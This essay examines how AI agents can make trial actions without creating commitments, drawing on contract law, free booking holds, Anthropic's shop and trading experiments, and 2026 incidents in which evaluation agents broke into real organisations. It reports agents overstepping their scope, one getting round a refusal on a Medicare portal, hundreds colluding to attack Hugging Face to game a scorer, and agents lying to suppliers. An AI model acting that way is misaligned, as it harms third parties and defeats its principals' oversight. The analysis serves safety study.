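> Hello. I'm an AI agent writing on behalf of the institute. We are comparing venues for a meeting of 40 people on 4 and 5 May. Is your hall free on those dates? One guest needs a kosher meal, and your terms allow an outside caterer if you agree. Could the caterer named below bring it? Please don't hold the dates for us yet. If you would rather deal with a person, my colleague's name and number are below.

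Before sending this, the agent should check its own log and those of any other agents working for the institute, in case one of them has already asked. It should send the message only once. If the office doesn't reply, the agent has learned nothing about the hall, and it should tell the institute so instead of sending reminders. If the institute later chooses the hotel, a one-line message would let the events manager stop planning for the meeting. The agent should include that message in its original request for approval.

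### When disclosure would spoil the test

These rules make some tests impossible. If landlords know that a researcher is checking whether they ignore applicants with foreign names, they will probably answer everyone. Teixeira and colleagues defended their imitation enquiries as similar to the "secret shopper" methods researchers often use to see how businesses really behave. When they emailed openly as researchers, they could learn whether a website said it followed the privacy laws, but not how staff would treat an ordinary user or whether they would treat users from different places differently.

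An agent checking a plan rarely needs to disguise who is asking. The institute wants to know whether the venue will host it, and a reply to an invented family would not show that. If the events manager dislikes dealing with AI agents, it is better to find out before the agent invites the guests, so that someone at the institute can phone instead.

When a test does need surprise, the organisation can sometimes agree to it in advance without knowing the details. A venue's owner could hire secret shoppers and tell the staff that a few enquiries that year will be tests. The staff still won't know which ones, but the owner is paying for their time and they have no reason to fear a lawsuit.

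Some useful studies can't get even that much consent, because a business that discriminates is unlikely to volunteer. There is a reasonable case for allowing a few of them when the public has a lot to gain, but people should make that decision and answer for it. An agent shouldn't decide by itself that its question justifies using a false name. An independent review should consider what recipients will think when they open the message, which the Princeton board left out of its decision. The researchers should also send few messages, avoid anything that sounds like a legal threat, and explain the study afterwards.

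The institute may still want to know whether families pay less for the hall. Its agent can ask for both price lists in the institute's own name. If the venue refuses, the institute will have to decide whether the hall is worth the quoted price.

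## Trials that create commitments

The agent asked the venue by email not to hold the dates, so the institute owes nothing, whatever the venue replies. If the agent had pressed "Book now" to see whether the form worked, the venue would have received a normal order.

A price on a website is usually an invitation to order. The customer's order is an offer, and the seller accepts it by confirming. If software sends the confirmation, an agent testing the booking form may learn that it works only when the institute is already liable for the hall. Accepting a caterer's quotation to find out whether the price still stands can also create a contract, because a firm quotation is often an offer. A message like "the job is yours if you can do a kosher meal" can create one too, even if the agent only wanted to know whether the caterer could provide the meal.

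### When nobody meant to buy

In the United States, the main law on contracts formed by software is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer. Under section 14 of the West Virginia Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, two pieces of software can form a contract even if no person knew what the software was doing or reviewed the terms. Software can also form a contract with a person.

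The drafters wanted to rule out the argument that there is no contract because no human intended one. In their view, the intention comes from programming and using the machine. But section 14 removes only that objection. Ordinary contract law still governs whether the two sides reached an agreement, and on what terms.

Ordinary contract law depends mostly on what the other side could reasonably understand, so a private intention to test something usually doesn't count. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia case from 1954, a couple signed an agreement on the back of a restaurant bill to sell their farm for $50,000. The husband later said he had been bluffing to make the buyer admit he didn't have the money. The court enforced the sale because the buyer had good reason to take it seriously.

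Even if the agent writes "test only" in its own log, the venue still has a booking, because nobody there can read the log. A booking in the name of "Test Test" might make a clerk suspicious, but it is less clear what happens if the venue's system confirms it automatically and no clerk sees the name.

Under Section 10 of the Act, a person who makes an error while dealing with a seller's software can avoid the effect of the error if the software gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must also report the error promptly, return or destroy whatever they received, as the seller instructs, and not have benefited from what they received.

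This rule won't help the institute much, because the drafters limited it to slips by human beings. If the agent types 400 guests instead of 40, the institute has to rely on the general law of mistake, or on a security procedure that both sides had agreed to use and the venue ignored. A test booking isn't a slip at all, since the agent makes it deliberately.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. According to the UN Information Service (2024), it covers contracts made with AI and dealings between machines. It is a template, so it has no force until a country enacts it. Under article 7, an automated system's action counts as the action of whoever "uses the system for that purpose", unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. The user can't escape responsibility just because the outcome was unexpected.

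Countries can add an optional article 8, which protects the user in some cases. The other party may not rely on an action if two conditions hold:

- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user didn't expect it.

An order for 4,000 lunches for a 40-person meeting might meet both conditions, but a test booking probably wouldn't. If the institute told its agent to try whatever might work, it could reasonably have expected a booking. A booking would be more surprising if the institute had told the agent not to book anything, but the venue couldn't have known about that instruction. The institute might still argue that it was using the agent to make enquiries, not to book halls, and so wasn't using it "for that purpose". The model law doesn't settle how narrowly to read those words.

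Most later work on these rules concerns getting countries to adopt them. The Commonwealth has drafted a model law to help members adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. Section 14 has covered contracts between machines for decades, so Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026), an account of an experiment in which agents traded with each other, goes too far in saying that the legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet". But neither section 14 nor the UNCITRAL text has a rule for an agent that orders something mainly to find out what will happen.

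### A promise the airline had to pay for

An untrue statement can cost the principal money even without a new contract. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund in time, but Air Canada refused it.

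The tribunal treated this as negligent misrepresentation, which required a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement made carelessly, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal member read this as a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that customers don't have to check one part of a website against another.

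Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. (The two tickets add up to $1,640.36. The tribunal used $1,630.36, so by its own method the damages should have been $10 higher.)

The tribunal didn't decide that the chatbot had changed the contract. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so a company that does produce its terms might fare better. As a small-claims decision, it doesn't bind other courts. It also concerned a business's duty to a consumer, so it doesn't readily extend to an institute that misleads a caterer.

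Even so, the reasoning is a warning about promises made as tests. Suppose the institute's agent writes "you have the job" to see whether the caterer will confirm a kosher menu, and the caterer then turns down other work. The agent would know that its statement was false when it made it, whereas Air Canada was careless about whether its chatbot's statement was true.

### Holds that cost nothing to cancel

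The agent can release a free hold and owe nothing, which makes it look safer, but nobody else can book the hall while the hold lasts.

A travel agent can reserve seats in seconds for passengers who may never fly, so airlines have long had rules about such bookings. Many forbid speculative bookings, which are made without a definite customer, and duplicate bookings, in which one passenger holds seats on several flights but can't take them all. The airline can cancel the seats and charge the agency a penalty, usually through a debit memo. Some airlines also forbid test bookings in the live system, which make real seats unavailable to other customers, and tell agencies to use the system's training mode, a kind of sandbox.

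Some short holds are legitimate. US rules require airlines to offer customers either a free 24-hour hold at the quoted fare or free cancellation within 24 hours, if they book at least a week before departure. An airline can spread the cost of this over thousands of seats, but a venue with one hall can't.

Checking a card can create another sort of hold. To confirm that a card is good, a hotel may ask the bank to set aside an amount without taking it. The cardholder can't spend that money until the hotel releases it or the authorisation expires, which can take days. If an agent tests its card at five hotels and each sets aside $500, the institute has $2,500 less to spend, and the bank may decline the real deposit.

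Suppose the agent places two-day holds on five venues so that the institute can compare them, and then keeps one. Each venue has a 20% chance that another customer will ask for the same dates during the hold. Half of these customers will wait for the hold to end, and half will book elsewhere. If a customer books elsewhere, the venue has a 40% chance of filling the dates later. A two-day booking earns the venue $2,000 after costs.

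The chance that a released venue loses a booking is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 6%, so each loses $120 on average, and the four together lose $480. In a busy week, more customers ask, but the venue is also more likely to fill the dates afterwards:

| | Ordinary week | Busy week |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that another customer asks, per venue | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of filling the dates later | 40% | 80% |
| Average loss to the four venues | $480 | $640 |
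| Average number of customers sent elsewhere | 0.4 | 1.6 |

In the busy week, the venues lose only a third more money, but they turn away four times as many customers, who will also find it harder to get another hall. Neither the $480 nor the $640 includes those customers' losses.

The institute gains much less than the venues lose. Suppose it would have held its favourite venue anyway. The other four holds help only if the institute changes its mind and another customer would otherwise have taken its new choice. If the first has a 50% chance, the second has a 20% chance in an ordinary week, and settling for the next-best hall costs the institute $300, the extra holds are worth 0.5 × 0.2 × $300 = $30. The agent would be imposing a $480 loss on the venues to gain $30 for the institute, and because the holds are free, only the gain would appear in the institute's accounts.

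Venues choose to offer free holds and could charge for them, but they set those terms for people who had to phone each venue. An agent can hold twenty halls before the first manager notices. If the institute needs a hold, the agent should narrow the choice of venues first, then request a hold that the venue may release as soon as somebody else wants the dates. Some venues already work this way, giving the first customer a day to confirm when a second one asks.

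### What a shopkeeping agent promised

Anthropic's *Project Vend* shows what can happen when an agent makes commitments before checking them. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. The emails it wrote to wholesalers went only to Andon Labs, so it couldn't bind an outside supplier.

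Claudius quoted prices for metal cubes without researching what they cost, then sold them at a loss. The shop's value fell most when it bought a lot of these cubes. Customers talked Claudius into offering discount codes, and it let others use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave away items, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. For a time it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up. After a discussion with an employee, it announced that it would end the discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

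Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the next phase, in which newer models ran the shop with better tools and an AI "CEO" supervised Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the CEO agent tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. It approved about eight requests for leniency for each one it refused. Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money despite the CEO.

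A simple rule that Claudius had to look up prices and delivery dates before quoting them helped more. Its prices rose and its promised waits got longer, but both were more realistic. The rule worked because Claudius checked before making an offer, when it could still fix a mistake without consequences.

Claudius had no way to pay for anything in this phase, so a person had to approve each purchase, but it still made promises. When one employee proposed a contract for onions, the CEO agent was ready to fix the price of 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the price moved. If the price had risen to $0.80, the top of the range the agent had found, the shop would have owed $60. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security officer, though it had no authority to hire anyone,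 and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage.

A test at the *Wall Street Journal* was more expensive. In Joanna Stern's account, republished by To Vima, journalists talked the agent into buying a PlayStation 5, a live fish and bottles of wine, and it gave them all away. One journalist used a fake company rule to get it to cut every price to zero. By then the shop was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newspaper later returned the PlayStation.

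*Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, by Wilkins, reports that the agent at first needed approval for each order and could later spend up to $80 on its own. A PlayStation costs several times that, so either a person approved the purchase or the limit didn't hold. A limit on each order is weak because an agent can place many orders (thirteen at $80 come to $1,040). Such a limit also doesn't stop an agent from giving away stock.

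People were trying to trick the agent in both tests, and Anthropic's staff and the journalists were unusually good at it. The losses therefore don't show how much an agent would lose when dealing with an ordinary events office. The onion contract is more worrying because a friendly proposal was enough to persuade the agents.

### Buying and negotiating in 2026

*Project Deal* gave agents more freedom. Anthropic ran the experiment in December 2025 with 69 employees, who each told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents negotiated with each other for a week without checking back with them. The agents made 186 deals, together worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. On average, the employees rated the deals as fair. One agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had, a mistake it could have avoided by asking him.

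Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market in parallel, in which the deals weren't real. They show that one negotiation reveals little about a price. The same seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Claude Opus 4.5 did the selling and for $38 when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did. An agent that accepts an offer of $38 "to test the market" would sell the bicycle and learn only what one weak negotiator got that day. Anthropic adds that agents should not be deployed like this in the real world. Everyone in the experiment had agreed beforehand to honour the deals, but an ordinary venue or caterer would not have.

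Outside suppliers did have to deal with the agent in a later Andon Labs venture, a café in Stockholm. Its manager is an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. According to Andon Labs, quoted in Willison (2026), Mona ordered 120 eggs, though the café has no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that need fresh ones. When Mona noticed a mistake, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order. Mona could then treat the order as corrected only because someone at the supplier had dropped other work to deal with it.

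Mona also had contracts with bakeries, and sometimes ordered far too much bread and sometimes none, which left the café without sandwiches on some days. The café started with a budget of over $21,000 and had taken $5,700 in sales by the time PC Gamer published *Google AI bot put in charge of Swedish coffee shop*. According to Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*, Mona also signed a three-year electricity contract, which may last longer than the surplus eggs and 6,000 napkins that got most of the attention.

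Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* describes an earlier Andon Labs simulation of a vending business in which the agent promised customers refunds and never paid them. It also lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get a better deal. If the meeting agent accepts a quotation as a test and then ignores the invoice, it will have treated the venue much as the vending agent treated its customers.

### Asking without agreeing

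The agent can learn most of what it needs to know from a non-binding quotation. It can ask how long a price is good for instead of accepting the price to see whether it still stands. If the venue agrees to keep the offer open until Friday, the institute can wait until then to decide.

The agent should also state in its message that nothing is agreed yet. The email to the caterer could include the line "This is a request for a price, not an order, and only my colleague named below can accept it." In some countries, lawyers use the phrase "subject to contract" for the same purpose. The agent's actions must match that line. If it writes "not an order" in the comments box and then presses "Book now", the venue receives conflicting messages, and its software will probably process the booking. If a website has no way to request a quotation, the agent should stop before the last page and write to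 the venue instead.

A spending limit helps if it covers everything the principal could end up owing. Suppose the institute has allowed 50 for cancellation fees, and the agent reserves ten hotel rooms at 150 each, with free cancellation until 1 May. The agent has spent nothing, but if it misses the deadline, the institute owes 1,500. The limit should apply to the most the institute could owe on all open commitments combined, and the agent should count each reservation against it until the hotel confirms the cancellation. The institute also needs limits that aren't about money, such as no contract longer than a month and no more than one hold at a time.

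The principal should make any larger commitment. The agent can collect the quotations, fill in the form and list the cancellation terms, and then a person at the institute can read the last page and submit the form. That may take a day, and somebody else may book the hall in the meantime, but the person who submits the form will know that they are booking a hall.

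## Trials that reach the wrong target

An agent can get permission for a trial, weigh its risks and prepare a way to undo it, and still do harm because it is wrong about what it is acting on. It may confuse two venues that share a name, or mistake a live booking page for a demonstration. In 2026, several AI agents broke into real organisations' systems after mistaking them for part of an exercise. Others knew that a system was outside their task but entered it anyway to find something out.

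### A fictional company with a real website

Irregular tests the hacking ability of AI models for their developers. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. For one exercise, Irregular's engineers invented a medium-sized company, and the agent had to help a malicious employee get data out of the company's database. The firm normally checks that no real company or website has the invented name, but this time it missed a little-known website that did.

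OpenAI (2026) described one case in a post on 4 August. Its model was told to find hidden information in a simulated environment and that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the internet open. The model found a real website, apparently took it for the target, and broke in. It also found and used the site's administrator login details. Irregular discovered this, told OpenAI on 29 July and paused the tests. It had found no effects beyond the site's own data, but its audit was not finished.

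According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the agents' instructions gave both the target's name and the internal addresses where they should look for it. Nearly all runs stayed at those addresses. In the few that didn't, the agent had found something with the right name at an address that wasn't in the instructions, which was a clue that it was in the wrong place.

Irregular says agents reach the wrong target in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a long run. Monitoring software was unlikely to spot these runs because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to do suspicious things, so its logs are full of them.

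### Three organisations in Anthropic's tests

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that in six of those runs, Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached hadn't noticed the intrusions.

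In all six runs, Anthropic told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment, had misunderstood each other, and the model did have internet access.

| Model | What it entered or used | What it appeared to believe | Effects | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company with the same name as the fictional target | At first, that this was the target. Later, that the company was real, though in two runs it decided that a real company must be part of the exercise | The model took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data | No |
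| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | A public registry where programmers share software | That the registry was simulated | Harmful code ran on 15 real systems, and the model used a security company's login details to get further into its systems | No |
| An internal research model (one run) | One company's online application, after looking at about 9,000 possible targets | That everything was simulated, until it saw that the system had no connection with the exercise | The model broke into the application | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real |

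The Opus 4.7 runs and OpenAI's case aren't independent. According to Irregular, the disclosures by several developers trace back to the same exercise, so models from different companies made the same mistake about the same name.

Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the code on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that it was in a simulation. It didn't recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, although they were genuine, and it took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof that someone had staged them. The date was poor evidence, because a model normally runs some time after its training data ends, so a correct clock will show a date that looks late to it. Mythos 5 went on to interpret later events as part of the simulation. When strangers' security scanners began installing its code,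 it took them for scripted characters.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had false information and were doing what the test asked. That fairly describes how the runs began, but it fits the later part of the Opus 4.7 runs less well, because the model carried on after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic also says that how far Mythos 5 went to publish its code was less than ideal, whatever it believed about its surroundings, and plans more training on this.

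Only the newest of the three models stopped. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but warns against drawing strong conclusions from it, because the models encountered different targets and clues.

### Hugging Face and the search for the scorer

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July weren't confused about whether the attack was part of their task. The best account of their motives is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning.

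OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and meant each agent to work alone. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Stuck agents began looking for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board they had set up. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents could produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag. They hoped records at Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. METR judged learning this to be the main motive for the attack, ahead of stealing answers.

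As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were worried about, which means hundreds of agents attacked a company to learn how to get past something that didn't exist. Even if the check had existed, knowing how to get past it would have been useless to OpenAI, the agents' principal, which wanted to know whether the agents could do the tasks. An agent with an impossible task could have helped by reporting that the task was impossible.

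The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought the group's research would be useful and because they tended to help one another. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the result. A penalty on an agent's score doesn't deter it if it will give up that score for information, so raising the agent's own cost, *c*, may not prevent a harmful trial.

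Besides Hugging Face, the agents reached an asset belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that they also reached four accounts on four other public services. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

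METR had over a thousand very long transcripts to review and left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries the agents had faked, although the fakes METR saw were small tests. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. I still find METR's conclusion about the motive convincing, because METR had both the agents' private reasoning and their messages to each other.

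### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and its statistics portal lets anyone look up figures on medical services. In June, OpenAI gave an agent an internal test that involved finding information about public spending on medicine, and nobody had asked the agent to hack anything.

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent was refused some of the information it requested, then got around the restriction. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents released to parliament, reports that on 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. The non-public data included aggregate statistics and internal file names, according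 to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal that its model had also read parts of internal program files and settings, then created a small test file on the server and read it back. The agent had no right to be on the server, so the small size of the change made little difference. Creating the same file on a system the agent had permission to change would have been one of the milder kinds of trial. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything.

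OpenAI says its models were trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend", in a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The company hasn't published the agent's reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether the agent took the refusal as a limit or as a technical fault.

The Australian government's systems didn't detect the intrusion. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, but didn't tell the agency until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

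### How much this says about ordinary agents

Most of these agents were in hacking exercises, where their task was to break into systems. Anthropic ran its models without the filters and monitoring it adds to its public products, and it says those safeguards would have blocked what happened. The incidents also occurred in only six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500.

That rate doesn't carry over to other work. In most of the exercises, there may have been no real website with the same name for the agent to find. An ordinary agent hasn't been told that the websites it uses are simulated, so it is less likely to mistake a real website for an invented one. But it works with real websites all day, which gives it many more chances to contact the wrong one.

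The public list of incidents may also be incomplete. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a wiki and used it to share tips on cheating in tests. OpenAI replied that the case was similar to others it had disclosed, and that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. Affected organisations can't report incidents they don't notice, and neither Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, nor the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed theirs.

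The Medicare case is the most relevant to ordinary use. The agent was asked to look something up, as people ask agents to do every day, and it ended up inside a government server. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards, so the case doesn't show that a public product would have done the same. A single case also can't show how often this happens, but it does show that an agent can intrude without being given a hacking task.

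In most of these cases, the trouble started when the approach the agent was supposed to take didn't work. Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching its simulated target, and the research model couldn't reach its own. Many of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible, and the Medicare agent had been refused. If the institute's agent finds that the venue's calendar requires a staff password, it has learned that the calendar isn't public, and it should write to the events office instead of looking for another way in.

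### The investigations so far

Irregular has corrected the setup and plans to publish a white paper on running such tests safely, but it said its own audit was unfinished. Anthropic arranged to discuss an independent review with METR, and a later post still described that review as planned. METR has finished its report on Hugging Face. The report covers the agents' behaviour up to 13 July, but not the extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, or what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after that date.

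The Medicare case has drawn the strongest political response. OpenAI admitted to a parliamentary inquiry that its first responses "fell short", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports. On 10 November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered, but didn't publish the findings behind them. Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026) reports that Australia will set up a regulator and require AI companies to report hacks.

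No such duty exists yet. The recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that there is no start date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

Whether the intrusion was a crime also remains unsettled. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* describes the agent as having broken no current law. But it also reports that the federal police hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and the lack of an investigation doesn't show that the agent acted legally.

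### Confirming the target first

An agent that isn't sure whether a target is real can compare the expected harm of stopping with that of going ahead. Suppose that stopping a test needlessly does 1 unit of harm to the tester, and attacking a real organisation does 1,000 units of harm to that organisation. If the target is real with probability *q*, the expected harm is 1 − *q* from stopping and 1,000*q* from going ahead. The agent should go ahead only if *q* is below 1/1,001, or about 0.1%.

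The probability that a target is real can easily exceed that limit even when an agent correctly believes it is probably in a simulation. Suppose one test in 1,000 has an open internet connection by mistake, and the agent sees something that is 50 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The probability that the target is real is then about 5%. An agent that called the target fake would be right 19 times out of 20, but 5% is nearly 50 times the limit. Mythos 5 assessed which explanation was more likely, but it needed to assess whether it was sure enough to risk harming strangers.

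Agents are also bad at estimating probabilities like these, so a simple default is safer than a calculation. If an agent has any specific reason to doubt that a target is simulated, it should assume that the target is real. This goes further than OpenAI's rule that an agent must treat side effects as real unless someone has explicitly told it otherwise. Someone had given that assurance in Irregular's exercise, but an agent should rely on such a statement only while it fits what the agent sees.

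Before a trial, then, the agent should:

1. Compare the target with every detail it has, such as the address and the domain, and not only the name.
2. Find out who owns the target, using only sources it may read, and check that the owner has allowed or invited this kind of use.
3. Report back if the intended target is missing or refuses access, and not pick a substitute.
4. Repeat the check if something unexpected turns up during the trial, and pause until it has an answer.

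In the meeting case, another town might have a venue with the same name, so the agent can compare the address on the website with the one on last year's contract. Even if the booking page has placeholder text and looks like a demonstration, the agent shouldn't press "Book now" to see what happens, because plenty of real venues have unfinished websites.

These checks help an agent that has made a mistake, but they wouldn't have stopped the agents at Hugging Face, which knew they were acting out of scope. To prevent that kind of failure, the principal has to restrict what the agent can reach.

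### Whether cautious agents spoil the tests

This default makes it harder for testers to learn what an AI model could do in the hands of a real attacker, because a model that stops whenever its target looks real will appear less capable than it is. Making the exercise obviously fake doesn't help much, because it then no longer resembles an attack. Irregular similarly argues for sometimes allowing internet access, since real attackers have it and a test without it may miss risks that appear after release.

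The tester can remove most of the doubt, without making the exercise easier, by listing the exact addresses that belong to it. The agent may then attack anything on the list, however realistic it looks, and nothing else. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. But a list isn't enough by itself. In the UK institute's test, agents left the range even though their prompt had named its networks. The tester also has to block access to everything outside the exercise, except any services the test needs.

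Irregular now wants to check its invented names again before each run, because someone can register a matching domain after the first check. Testers could also use web addresses ending in ".test" or ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. A capable model would recognise those endings, which would make the test somewhat less realistic.

If an agent treats doubtful targets as real, tests of its behavior should become more informative, because it will act much the same in an exercise as outside one. If it is careful only with targets it believes are real, its conduct in an exercise is a poor guide to its conduct elsewhere. Tests of ability that need the open internet will still lose some value, but the alternative is to let the owner of an unrelated website bear the risk of someone else's experiment.
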